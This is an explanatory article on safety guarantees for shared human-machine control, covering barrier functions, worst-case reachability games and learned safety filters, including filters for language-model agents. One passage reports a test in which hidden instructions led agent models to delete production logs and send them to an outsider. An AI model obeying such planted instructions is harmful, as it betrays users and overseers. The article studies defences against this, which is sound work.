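# Safety guarantees for learned, adaptive systems with a human in the control loop

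## What counts as a safety guarantee when a person shares control

In shared control, a person and an automatic system act on the same machine at the same time. Some cars steer alongside the driver, some surgical robots keep the surgeon's instrument away from tissue it should not touch, and some insulin pumps adjust the dose while the wearer decides when and what to eat. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built systems that inferred what an operator was trying to do and adjusted the commands to match.

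Engineers now often train the automatic part on data instead of writing its rules by hand, which makes it a *learned system*. Some versions also keep changing their parameters during use, which makes them *adaptive systems*. Makers and regulators would like a proof that the person and machine are safe together. Such a proof needs a description of everything in the control loop, but nobody can fully describe a driver. Any guarantee must therefore use a substitute for that description, and guarantees differ mostly in which substitute they use.

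### A driver and a co-driver

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a co-driver for a car-racing simulator, which 83 people tried. The driver has a steering wheel, a throttle and a brake. At each time step, a neural network in the co-driver uses the driver's command and the state of the car to estimate the margin by which the car could still avoid leaving the track or touching another car after that command. If the margin is large enough, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the co-driver substitutes the closest command that keeps the margin. The driver sees and feels the result, which affects their next command.

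The driver is a *human in the loop*, someone who continuously feeds actions into the control system and reacts to what it does. The co-driver is the *assistant*, the automatic part that adds to, changes or replaces the person's commands. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that nobody can judge an assistant's outputs on their own, because the person's responses also affect the outcome. For example, a driver who finds that the co-driver always brakes in time for the hairpin may start braking later.

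### Ways of sharing control

The meaning of "shared control" varies widely. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) proposed a strict definition, in which a person and a robot interact at the same time, in a cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes warnings, which help only with perceiving, and *traded control*, where person and machine take turns. For questions of safety, it is better to consider all these forms, since one product may use several.

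With a *warning*, such as a lane-departure alarm, the assistant leaves the command alone and everything depends on the person's response.

An assistant can also add its own command to the person's. In the aircraft model in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026), the control input is the sum of the pilot's command and the assistant's. When the assistant outputs zero, the pilot flies the aircraft unassisted. An assistant command equal and opposite to the pilot's cancels it completely.

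*Blending* takes a weighted average of the driver's and the automation's commands. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, write it as u = λu_a + (1 − λ)u_d, where u_a is the automation's command, u_d the driver's, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that may vary with, say, the time left before a collision. The average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the driver steers left around an obstacle and the automation steers right, an even blend steers the car straight into it.

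A *safety filter* checks each proposed command and changes it only when the command would lead to a state the system can't recover from. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a fallback controller that can keep the system safe, a monitor that decides whether a proposed command is acceptable, and a rule for what to do when it isn't. The bluntest rule is *full override*, where the fallback controller takes over completely.

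Filtering and blending overlap in practice. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for a modified F-16 fighter that uses a single number to set how far it overrides the pilot. At 0 the pilot's command passes, at 1 a backup manoeuvre replaces it, and in between the system blends the two. Filtering is less common than blending in robotics research. Among 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues counted 32 that blended inputs and 18 that filtered them.

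When the person and the assistant disagree, the one with *final authority* decides which command the machine carries out. The hardware partly determines who that is. Marcano and colleagues explain that a driver whose steering wheel is mechanically coupled to the road wheels can override the automation by applying enough force, whereas drive-by-wire steering lets the designer give the automation final authority. The choice of who has final authority also limits what can be proved, and anyone writing a proof that covers every permitted human action has to deal with that limit.

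### Being safe now and being able to stay safe

The *failure set* is the set of states the system must never reach. For the racing car, it contains every state in which the car is off the track or touching another car. Being outside the failure set now is not enough, as Bajcsy and Fisac illustrate with a car approaching stopped traffic.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), can brake at no more than 8 m/s², and has no room to steer around the queue. It needs at least v²/(2a) = 25 metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its maximum braking deceleration. If it is still travelling at that speed 20 metres from the queue, it has not hit anything yet, but neither the driver nor the assistant can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it will hit the last vehicle at about 9 metres per second.

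The *safe set* contains the states from which some available control action can still keep the system out of the failure set forever. Here, it contains the combinations of distance and speed for which the distance to the queue is at least v²/(2a). In the race-track example of Wang and colleagues, five numbers describe a small car (two for position, then heading, speed and turning rate), and the safe set shrinks inward from the track's edges as the speed rises. Solving for the whole safe set on a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, which is one reason engineers use neural networks to approximate it. Singletary and colleagues' software instead simulates the backup manoeuvre forward from the current state, and counts the state as safe if the aircraft breaks no limit on the way and ends in a condition, such as level flight, that the backup is known to maintain.

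A *barrier function* turns the requirement to stay in such a set into a rule that applies at each instant. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on a set of safe states, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. For the car and the queue, h can be d − v²/(2a), the number of metres to spare, where d is the distance left. A common rule lets h shrink no faster than kh, for some constant k, so the car must use up its margin more slowly as the margin gets smaller. Once h reaches zero it may not fall at all, so the car never leaves the set.

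With a little calculus, the rule becomes a cap on acceleration, a(kh/v − 1). With k equal to one per second and the car still at 20 metres per second, the cap at 65 metres from the queue is 8 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage, so the driver notices nothing. At 45 metres the cap is zero, and the driver may hold speed but not add any. At 35 metres the car must brake at 4 m/s², and at 25 metres at the full 8 m/s². A filter that waits for the last moment would do nothing until 25 metres and then brake as hard as it could. Oh and colleagues prefer gradual filters because abrupt overrides startle drivers, but they note that a barrier function generally protects a smaller set than the full safe set. Wang and colleagues point out that there is also no universal method for finding a barrier function.

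These safety guarantees differ from *stability*, the property that a system's signals stay bounded or settle down. A lane-keeping system that swings the car a metre over the kerb and then returns it smoothly to the centre of the lane is stable but unsafe. A proof of stability therefore doesn't establish that the system avoids the failure set, and Hagenow and colleagues distinguish filters that preserve a robot's stability from filters that preserve safety.

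### What a proof promises

Formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems have given properties, requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to verify (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). The verifier returns either yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the result is no. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the relation as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M has property P in environment E. Engineers write E down to make their assumptions about the environment explicit.

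A *formal guarantee* is therefore a conclusion that holds in every case its assumptions allow. Unlike testing, it covers cases that no tester thought of, but it does not apply outside its assumptions. The calculation above assumed braking at 8 m/s². On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop, and a filter that still assumes 25 metres will let it crash even though the mathematics is correct. The stated circumstances and assumptions under which a guarantee is meant to hold are its *operating conditions* (engineers say "operational design domain").

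When a person is in the loop, the operating conditions have to include assumptions about the person's behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac specify these as a set of *permitted human actions* (they say "allowable"), the actions that a proof assumes the person may take in a given situation. The designer can include everything the person could physically do or choose a narrower set. They prove that the filtered system never enters the failure set if the monitor judges the starting state safe under the fallback controller and the person's actions stay inside the permitted set. The monitor also has to predict correctly whether the fallback will succeed. The failure set consists of the assistant's internal estimates, so a hazard that its sensors miss can do harm without contradicting the theorem.

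### What the person and the learning add

Unlike a brake, a driver has no data sheet. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list all the variables that matter for a car in city traffic. Verification engineers usually handle this kind of uncertainty with a model that allows more behaviour than can really occur. This works well for computer hardware, but for people it tends to produce large numbers of reported failures that depend on things no one would do.

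People also take time to react. Uzun and Yildiz model the pilot with an equation whose input is the gap between the aircraft's desired and actual pitch, with one constant for anticipation and another for the lag of nerves and muscles. Delay changes the safe set. If a driver has to brake after a warning and takes one second to react, the car in the example needs 45 metres to stop instead of 25.

The person's intentions also matter. An *unintended error* is an action or omission whose result the person did not want, such as a slip or a late reaction, whereas a deliberate risk is chosen. Oh and colleagues note that inexperienced drivers often miss the braking point before a hairpin, while a racing driver may decide to attempt a risky overtaking move on a sharp turn. The driver who missed the braking point will probably welcome the correction, but the one who is overtaking may fight it or switch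 the system off. A filter that receives only the command and the state of the machine cannot distinguish the two cases. In the F-16 flights of Singletary and colleagues, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the filter could not distinguish those commands from mistakes.

Finally, the person adapts to the assistant. Marcano and colleagues report that under traded control drivers normally trust the automation too much and fail to take back control at short notice. Abbink and colleagues add loss of skill, another problem familiar from aviation. They hoped that continuous sharing would ease these problems but conceded in 2018 that solid evidence was lacking. This adaptation complicates a safety proof, because a model fitted to drivers before they had the assistant may no longer describe them a year later.

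Learning makes it harder to guarantee the safety of the machine's side of the loop. The US aviation regulator's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA) says that conventional aviation assurance assumes a designer can explain every aspect of the design. A trained network does not come with such an explanation, and often it has no specification either. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects, and suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from everything.

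The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Learning AI is the harder case because it changes after testing. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, observe that traditional methods assume a finished system and predictable operating conditions. A robot that learns new tasks from its co-workers meets neither assumption. Eder and colleagues propose moving part of the assurance to runtime, with a monitor that checks only the behaviour the robot is currently adopting, which is far less work than checking every behaviour it might learn.

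### Grades of assurance

The word "guarantee" covers claims of very different strength. For the car and the queue, they look like this:

| Grade | The claim | What it takes for granted about the driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For every human action | The car never hits the queue, whatever the driver does | Nothing beyond the physical range of the controls |
| For permitted human actions | The car never hits the queue while the driver's actions stay within a stated set | The driver never leaves that set |
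| Given a model of the person | The car never hits the queue if the driver behaves as the model does, say by reacting within one second | The model fits this driver, with this assistant |
| With a stated probability | At most one drive in 10,000 ends in a collision | Future drivers resemble those behind the data or the probability model |
| Relative to the unaided person | The outcome is no worse, or worse by at most a stated amount, than the same driver would produce alone | Someone can establish what the driver would have done alone |
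| A measured reduction in unintended errors | Drivers with the assistant run into queues by mistake less often than comparable drivers without it | The drivers in the study resemble those who will use the system |

Each of these claims also depends on assumptions about the machine and the road. They are ordered only roughly by strength. A relative guarantee can be an exact theorem and still permit a crash. If the driver alone would have hit the queue, an assistant that lets the car hit it at the same speed still satisfies the guarantee. A guarantee can also belong to more than one grade. Uzun and Yildiz's guarantee is both relative and model-based, because it limits how far the assisted flight may depart from the same pilot's unassisted flight, which they compute from a pilot model.

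The grades of guarantee differ in whether they cover risks that a person takes deliberately. A guarantee for every human action covers both a reckless overtaking move and a missed braking point. A guarantee for permitted actions may not cover the reckless move, since Bajcsy and Fisac expressly allow a designer to exclude harmful acts that the person commits knowingly. A measured reduction in unintended errors leaves out deliberate risks, and if drivers respond to the assistant by choosing to go faster, errors can fall while crashes do not.

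## Proofs that cover every permitted human action

Suppose a driver can accelerate a car into a queue of stopped traffic, and the car obeys the driver whenever the driver and the driving assistant disagree. Nobody can prove that the car avoids the queue for every possible driver action, because accelerating into the queue is one of those actions. Better sensors or a better-trained assistant would not change this, since the driver can still overrule the assistant. The designer has to take some authority away from the driver, restrict the set of permitted human actions, or settle for a weaker guarantee.

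A car travelling towards the queue at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with no room to steer around it, needs about 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the assistant can brake by itself and the driver cannot cancel the braking, it can stop the car in time from any larger gap. If the assistant can only sound a warning, it must also allow for the distance the car covers while the driver reacts, which brings the total to 101 metres for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and 131 metres for 2.5 seconds.

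At a gap of 110 metres, the assistant with its own brakes could wait 1.8 seconds and still stop in time. With a warning alone, the outcome depends on what the driver does in that time. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops about 9 metres short of the queue. One who takes 2.5 seconds has 35 metres left to brake and hits the last vehicle at about 18 m/s. The maker of the warning system can therefore promise only that the car will stop if the driver brakes fully within 1.8 seconds, which restricts the permitted actions. Alternatively, it can report how often drivers in a trial stopped in time, which is a weaker claim.

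*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller designed to keep a machine within its limits whatever the user commands, while changing the command as little as possible. In a simulated task with 66 participants, task load, trust and perceived control improved, which suggests that people don't necessarily resent an assistant that takes authority from them. But a driver who cannot overrule the assistant also cannot correct its mistakes, such as braking for a shadow.

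Sometimes a system cannot override a person's actions. A car maker can install a filter on the driver's braking commands, but it cannot control where a pedestrian walks, and a chatbot cannot stop its user from acting on an answer. In these cases a proof has to specify which human actions are permitted.

### The worst-case game

Once the designer has chosen the permitted actions, control engineers model the worst a person could do with them as a game. The assistant tries to keep the system out of the failure set, while a virtual adversary picks the person's actions and tries to force the system into it. Few real people behave like the adversary, but an assistant that can keep the system out of the failure set against it can do so whatever permitted actions the person takes.

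The calculation needs a margin function ℓ(x), which measures how far state x is from failure and becomes negative inside the failure set. For the car, ℓ can simply be the distance to the queue. The score of a whole run is the smallest margin at any moment, because one collision spoils a run however well the rest of it goes. The *safety value function* V(x) is the score from state x when both sides play as well as they can. It satisfies a recursive equation named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who worked on such games in the 1950s:

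V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max_a min_b V(f(x, a, b)) }

Here a is the assistant's action, b is the person's action, and f(x, a, b) is the state that follows. To calculate the right-hand side, we first find the most damaging permitted human action for each assistant action. We then choose the assistant action whose worst case is least bad, and take the smaller of that worst-case value and the present margin. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it treats the person as an adversary who sees the assistant's action before responding.

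Since V appears on both sides of the rule, engineers first set V equal to ℓ everywhere, then apply the rule repeatedly. Each round accounts for one more future step, and the values never rise. When they stop changing, the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. From any other state, the adversary can force a failure.

Whether a state is safe can depend on which driver actions are permitted. Suppose the assistant's brakes contribute −8 m/s², the driver's accelerator contributes up to +3 m/s², and the two can act together, with their effects adding. The adversary holds the accelerator down, so the car slows at only 5 m/s² and needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s. The value is 20 at a gap of 110 metres and −10 at 80 metres. If the designer instead assumes that the driver releases the accelerator once the assistant brakes, the car needs only 56 metres and the value at 80 metres rises to 24, which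 changes that state from unsafe to safe. If the accelerator could contribute +8 m/s² and the adversary held it down, the car would never slow down and no gap would be large enough.

The value function also provides a safety filter. For each proposed command, the filter calculates V for the state that would result if the command were followed by the most damaging permitted reply. If V is negative, the filter substitutes the assistant's best worst-case action. Engineers call it *least restrictive* because it allows every command from which the system could still recover. Wang and colleagues warn that it can produce erratic motion when the source of the commands keeps pushing the system towards the edge of the safe set, as a determined driver might.

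The filter works whatever the source of the commands, which makes it attractive for learned systems. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used one to protect a small drone while its controller learned, by trial and error, to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The drone never crashed during the learning. Their adversary represented everything that their simple model of the drone left out, such as aerodynamic effects, and they had to choose limits on its strength. Looser limits shrink the safe set and make the filter intervene more, but if the limits are too tight, the real system may do something the proof doesn't cover. Designers face the same choice when the adversary represents a person.

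According to *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), solving the game on a grid is impractical beyond about seven variables. The neural networks that approximate V in larger problems do not provide the exact guarantee.

### The human–AI safety filter

Bajcsy and Fisac extended the game from physical machines to AI systems in general, including chatbots. They replace the position and speed of a car with the AI's internal state, z. For a chatbot, z could be a neural network's encoding of the conversation so far. The set of permitted human actions depends on z. The AI's *inferred failure set* is also defined in terms of z, and contains every internal state in which the AI assesses that something may have gone wrong.

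Their theorem is that z never enters the inferred failure set, provided that the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback and the person stays within the permitted set. This holds for any policy the AI uses for its ordinary tasks. The proof works one step at a time. The filter accepts an action only if the fallback would still succeed afterwards, so a working fallback is always available if the filter rejects the next action.

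Because the theorem holds for any policy, a company could retrain the part of the model that chooses its answers without proving the theorem again. The same is not true of retraining the part that produces z, since the monitor, the permitted set and the inferred failure set all depend on it.

**The person stays within the permitted actions.** This premise is always true if the designer permits everything the person could physically do. If the designer excludes harmful acts that a person commits knowingly, the AI has to estimate what the person knows. In one of Bajcsy and Fisac's examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, the chatbot suggests taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. If the chatbot's internal state wrongly represents the child as understanding the danger, the permitted set may exclude this action. The theorem would still be true, but its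 guarantee would not cover the action, which could start a fire.

**The monitor is accurate.** This premise is hard to meet with a learned monitor. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, for agents built on language models. In their driving simulation, it approved 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but it also approved 44% of those from which the fallback could not recover.

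Bajcsy and Fisac's version of the recursive equation can also mask a bad outcome, because it averages over what the AI might observe next. An action can score well on average and still lead, after one unlucky observation, to a state where failure is unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that approximate learned components will probably limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

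Hardware can break this premise too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs in practice, including up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can perform, and a fallback for when the filter's calculation fails. A fault in shared power or memory can disable both the controller and its safeguard.

The theorem applies only if the system starts in a safe state. A filter that switches on at 30 m/s and 40 metres from the queue doesn't meet this condition, because no fallback works from there. The condition matters most for systems that people switch on mid-task. The designer can prevent the filter from activating in an unsafe state, but the person then has to handle a situation that the assistant could not.

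Even if all three premises hold, the inferred failure set may differ from what Bajcsy and Fisac call the *privileged failure set*, which contains the states of the world and of the person's mind in which a critical human need actually goes unmet. A car can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not detect that an answer has deeply upset someone. To guarantee against harm, a designer would also have to show that the AI's internal state enters the inferred failure set whenever harm occurs, which the theorem neither proves nor requires.

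Bajcsy and Fisac suggest several ways to fill in the inferred failure set. Designers can write general rules or draw on a model's common sense about hazards. Users can state their own needs, such as an allergy. The AI may also have to infer needs that a user never mentions, for example when a past trauma makes a topic distressing. The AI is most likely to miss a harm in this last case, because neither the designer nor the user has told it what to look for.

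A designer can also specify the failure set too narrowly. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier-function filter can enforce its stated limit perfectly while other parts of the system's state grow without bound, even when they would have stayed bounded without the filter. This might happen on a self-balancing scooter, which has to roll its wheels forward under a rider who tips forward to keep the rider upright. A filter that forbids the wheels to cross a line can keep them behind it while the rider falls over. Choi and colleagues give mathematical conditions that rule out such unbounded growth, and recommend that designers check them for each barrier function they use.

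### Filters for language assistants

Several groups have since tried to build safety filters for language models. The simplest filters treat the text as the thing to control. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to produce each next piece of text, and defines the safe region with learned classifiers. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) requires the text to keep a set distance from the boundary of toxicity, so that a small modelling error does not carry it across. The paper illustrates the improvement on a small model.

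Both filters define failure only by how a classifier labels the model's output, not by how the reader responds. But "take a bowl" is harmless text that becomes dangerous only through what the child does next.

Pandya and colleagues instead define failure by consequences, such as a collision or an overspent budget. They also object to safeguards that can only refuse, because an agent that refuses to steer a car heading toward an obstacle can cause the crash. In their simulations, a safeguard that could only stop had the lowest failure rate, but only because it was allowed to end the simulation before the car hit anything.

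The ReGuard filter is a small language model trained on the outcomes of simulated runs. When it steered the simulated car from written descriptions of the scene, 18.8% of runs failed, compared with 13.2% for a controller with direct access to the true positions. In a shopping task, the agent had to remove items from a cart to bring the total under a $50 limit. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same number as the much larger GPT-4o.

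In a third task, the filter had no control of the machine. ReGuard could only give advice, in ordinary sentences, to a driver played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action. The crash rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with a simulated driver of no particular character, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one that listened only to advice it found urgent. These were small models and no real person took part, so the exact rates are weak evidence about human drivers. But the experiment does isolate the effect of authority, because ReGuard always had the correct action and could not impose it.

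Designers have more control over *tool calls*, the commands a language model uses to operate other software, because a filter can block them before they take effect. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files or has received confirmation for a change. The filter lists the permitted calls for each combination of facts, and the designers then calculate the worst that any agent could do with those calls. This version of the game treats the AI itself as the adversary, so the result covers any language model the designers later put behind the filter.

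The guarantee limits the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps, at a stated confidence level. In a file-system test with six language-model agents and one scripted agent, the filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. Without it, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the agent. About a quarter of the episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and send them to an outsider. The strongest model followed it in 31 of 39 attacks without the filter, and the filter blocked all of them. One weaker model completed its task more often with the filter, because a blocked call made it go back and get the confirmation it had skipped.

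In this proof, the human's main role is to take over when the system halts. Halting and handing over to a human is always a permitted action, and Baheri and Wei assume that it ends the episode safely. That is usually reasonable for file management, but handing control of a car to the driver at 30 m/s may itself be dangerous. The proof also excludes environments that respond differently to different agents. A file system deletes a file the same way whichever agent asks, but a person may follow a suggestion from an assistant they trust and ignore the same suggestion from another. The guarantee therefore does not carry over directly to an assistant that acts through a person.

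In conversation, what a filter should permit also depends on what the user wants. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor that follows a whole conversation and sends the assistant guidance at each turn. The monitor has to infer the user's intent from the conversation alone. If it intervenes too readily, the assistant starts refusing legitimate requests.

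### The price of caution

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) argues that guaranteeing safety against an adversarial human would be impossible, or would at least make a robot much less useful. A robot car would have to keep a very large distance from every other driver, since any of them might try to ram it. In the braking example, allowing for a driver who holds the accelerator down requires an extra 34 metres of road, and most drivers would never notice any benefit. Bajcsy and Fisac also concede that an AI that always followed its safety policy would probably be too cautious to be very useful. A least-restrictive filter helps, but if the set of permitted human actions is very wide, the safe set is small and even this filter has to intervene often.

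Narrowing the permitted set to exclude reckless actions also removes protection from drivers who take those actions by mistake, because the set does not distinguish actions by intention. For example, a designer might exclude accelerating towards a queue because no sensible driver would do it, but a driver who presses the wrong pedal does exactly that. Unintended errors of this kind are among the main reasons for having an assistant.

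Inala and colleagues propose to assume as little as possible about ordinary behaviour and something definite about emergencies. The designer specifies a *backup action* for the robot, such as braking gently in a straight line, and a set of backup actions for the human, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering within certain limits. Otherwise the human may do anything that keeps them safe. The proof requires three things of them:

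- They always put avoiding a collision ahead of their other goals.
- They allow for the possibility that the robot will take its backup action.
- When they can no longer guarantee their own safety, they take one of the human backup actions.

Before each move, the robot's software calculates every state that could follow if the robot made that move and then braked, while the human chose freely among the backup actions. If all those states are free of collisions and both vehicles end up at rest, the robot may make the move. Otherwise it brakes. Inala and colleagues prove that the robot then never collides with a human who meets the assumptions, provided that both vehicles start at rest. They call this "safety modulo fault", where "fault" means that the human departed from the assumptions, whether or not the human is to blame.

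Inala and colleagues tested the method on merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic. With simulated humans, the robot was always safe and reached its goal faster than a conventional controller that planned around the human's predicted path. Then 18 real people controlled the other vehicle from a keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to get there before the robot. The robot was not always safe with them, and the conventional controller was somewhat safer. The researchers had tuned the backup actions as aggressively as the simulated humans allowed, and they suggest more conservative settings based on real drivers. That would probably improve safety, but it would also lose some of the method's speed advantage.

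Another reply is to narrow the set of permitted human actions during the interaction, as the robot learns what the person is trying to do. Hu studies a *belief-space filter*, which tracks the probability of each of several explanations of the person's behaviour, each with its own set of possible actions. When an explanation's probability drops below a threshold, the filter removes that explanation's actions from the permitted set, and it restores them if the probability rises again.

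In Hu's simulation, an autonomous car meets someone crossing the road, either a pedestrian or the rider of a Segway, a self-balancing scooter. The pedestrian can move along the road at up to 2 m/s, the rider at up to 8 m/s. Once the car assigns a high enough probability to a pedestrian, it no longer has to prepare for the higher speed. The game now includes the car's estimate of which one it has met as well as physical positions, so the filter can account for how that estimate will soon improve.

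Over 1,000 trials against an adversarial opponent, this filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of runs, and the car finished its task in 99.8%. With a filter that considered only physical positions, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%. An exact worst-case filter would never have failed from a safe start, so these results reflect the neural networks that approximated the two filters more than the theory of worst-case safety. Still, they are evidence against the idea that the wider permitted set is always safer in practice.

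The new assumption is that the inference is right. Hu calls this the *Inference Hypothesis*, which requires the person's actual action at every moment to fit at least one explanation that the filter has not yet discarded. The simulated opponent learned to attack this assumption by moving in ways that kept the car's inference uncertain. In a separate set of 20,000 trials, the inference failed in 475, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely. Of the other 19,525 trials, 100 (about 0.5%) ended unsafely.

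Hu proposes predicting where the inference will fail and using the filter only elsewhere. A trained classifier rejected 4.67% of the starting states in a test set as untrustworthy. The system can then switch to a more cautious filter if one is available. Otherwise, in assisted driving, it hands control back to the driver. This preserves the car's guarantee by excluding the hard cases, which the driver must then handle at short notice. Fisac and colleagues describe handovers to human pilots as notoriously prone to accidents.

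Fisac and colleagues suggest checking the assumption while the system runs. Their drone continually compared its motion with the limits used in the safety calculation. When they switched on a fan it had never encountered, the drone detected the mismatch and backed away from the region where its model had become unreliable. Without the check, the same disturbance could drive the drone into the ground.

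An assistant could monitor a driver in the same way and widen the set of permitted actions as soon as the driver did something outside it. Whether this helps depends on how much room is left to stop. Consider a car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres from the queue, with an assistant designed on the assumption that the driver will release the accelerator. The car is still inside the assistant's safe set, because it would need only 56 metres to stop. If the driver keeps the pedal down, the assistant can detect this at once, but the car now needs 90 metres to stop and hits the queue at about 17 m/s.

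## Statistical guarantees when the safety check is learned

The exact value function V is impractical to compute for most real machines, because the standard method stores V at every point of a grid that covers all combinations of the state variables. Wang and colleagues used a grid of about 159 million points for the small car on the race track, which has five state variables. A sixth variable with 50 grid points would raise that to about 8 billion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables on standard hardware, close to Hu's figure of about seven.

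The racing co-driver built by Oh and colleagues uses 133 numbers, including the slip of the tyres, the distances to the track edges and the position of the nearest opponent. A grid with only two points for each number would have about 10⁴⁰ states, so they trained a neural network to estimate the value function. Over three weeks, their software drove 12.8 million time steps in the simulator and repeatedly steered the car into dangerous situations, because that is when drivers need the filter.

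### A barrier condition for each command

A filter that uses V has to predict which state each command will lead to. That normally takes a model of the car, and the racing simulator does not reveal its equations. Oh and colleagues get around this by making the command an input to the network. They define Q(x, u) as the smallest margin over a whole run that starts in state x with command u and continues with the best possible commands:

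Q(x, u) = min { ℓ(x), V(f(x, u)) }, where V(x) = max_u Q(x, u)

Here ℓ(x) is the present margin, meaning the distance to the track edge or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller, and f(x, u) is the next state. The equation has no adversary standing in for the driver, because the co-driver has final authority and can replace any command. At each step, the filter picks the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

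Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where γ is a number the designer chooses, at least 0 and less than 1.

To see why this keeps the car safe, suppose it is in the safe set, so V(x) ≥ 0. By definition, Q(x, u) is never larger than V(f(x, u)), the value of the next state, so any command that passes the test leads to a state whose value is at least γV(x). Since γV(x) is not negative, the next state is also in the safe set.

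The filter also needs at least one command that passes. The command with the highest Q has Q(x, u) = V(x), and V(x) ≥ γV(x) because V(x) is not negative and γ is less than 1, so that command always passes. It leads to another safe state, so the same argument applies at every later step. Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*.

With γ = 0, this is a least-restrictive filter. Values closer to 1 make it intervene earlier and more gently. At the co-driver's rate of 30 decisions a second, γ ≈ 0.967 corresponds to the rule for the car and the queue with k = 1 per second.

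### What goes wrong when the network is slightly off

The proof relies on an exact relation between Q at one step and V at the next, which a trained network satisfies only approximately. Suppose the network's estimate of Q is never wrong by more than ε. The command it ranks highest can then be worse than the best one by 2ε, so the real value can fall by 2ε at each step even if the filter always applies that command. If ε is 5 centimetres, then at 30 steps a second the margin can shrink by 3 metres every second. Real errors would rarely all point the same way, but a proof has to cover the case where they do. Nobody has established such an ε for the racing network.

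Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee depends on the learned function being valid, which they say they did not focus on establishing. As evidence of safety, they instead rely on their simulator study, in which drivers with the filter had almost no failures.

Even a perfect network would not have guaranteed that there would be no collisions, because Oh and colleagues treated the opponents as part of the environment during training rather than as adversaries. A filter that allowed for adversarial opponents would forbid overtaking, since such an opponent could swerve into any car that drew alongside.

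### Checking the network against a model or a sample

One repair is to verify the network mathematically. The verifier has to show that no state the network classifies as safe is in the failure set, and that from each such state some command leads to another state classified as safe. Because there are infinitely many states, the verifier works with whole regions and calculates bounds on what can happen in each. Wang and colleagues describe methods that use the machine's equations to calculate where a region of states can lead. The computation these methods need can grow far more slowly with the number of variables than the computation a grid needs. However, the calculated regions have to be larger than the true ones to avoid missing any reachable state, and the excess can accumulate until the result is useless. The methods also can't be applied to the racing simulator, which does not provide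 the machine's equations.

Engineers can reduce the work by verifying the learned fallback while the system runs, and only from the state that the next command would lead to. Each calculation then covers one small region, but it has to finish within a fraction of a second.

Sampling is an easier way to check the network. Engineers draw random states from those the network classifies as safe and run the fallback from each. They then raise the threshold for classifying a state as safe above zero until none of the remaining sampled states leads to a failure. This bounds, at a stated confidence, the share of remaining states from which the fallback would fail. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) mentions such corrections but does not apply one to its own filter, which it calls uncertified.

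However, a person does not visit states at random. In Sahin and colleagues' tests on a full-size car, a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor, and the filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time. Such a driver spends much of the session near the edge of the safe set, where errors in the network matter most. A network that is wrong on 1% of all states could be wrong on a much larger share of the states this driver reaches.

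### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's errors on held-out data to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, so it suits data from people.

Suppose a network predicts a pedestrian's path. Engineers record K encounters that they did not use for training and note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. To cover 99% of new encounters, they sort these K errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.99(K + 1), rounded up. The car then treats everything within that distance of the predicted path as a place the pedestrian might be.

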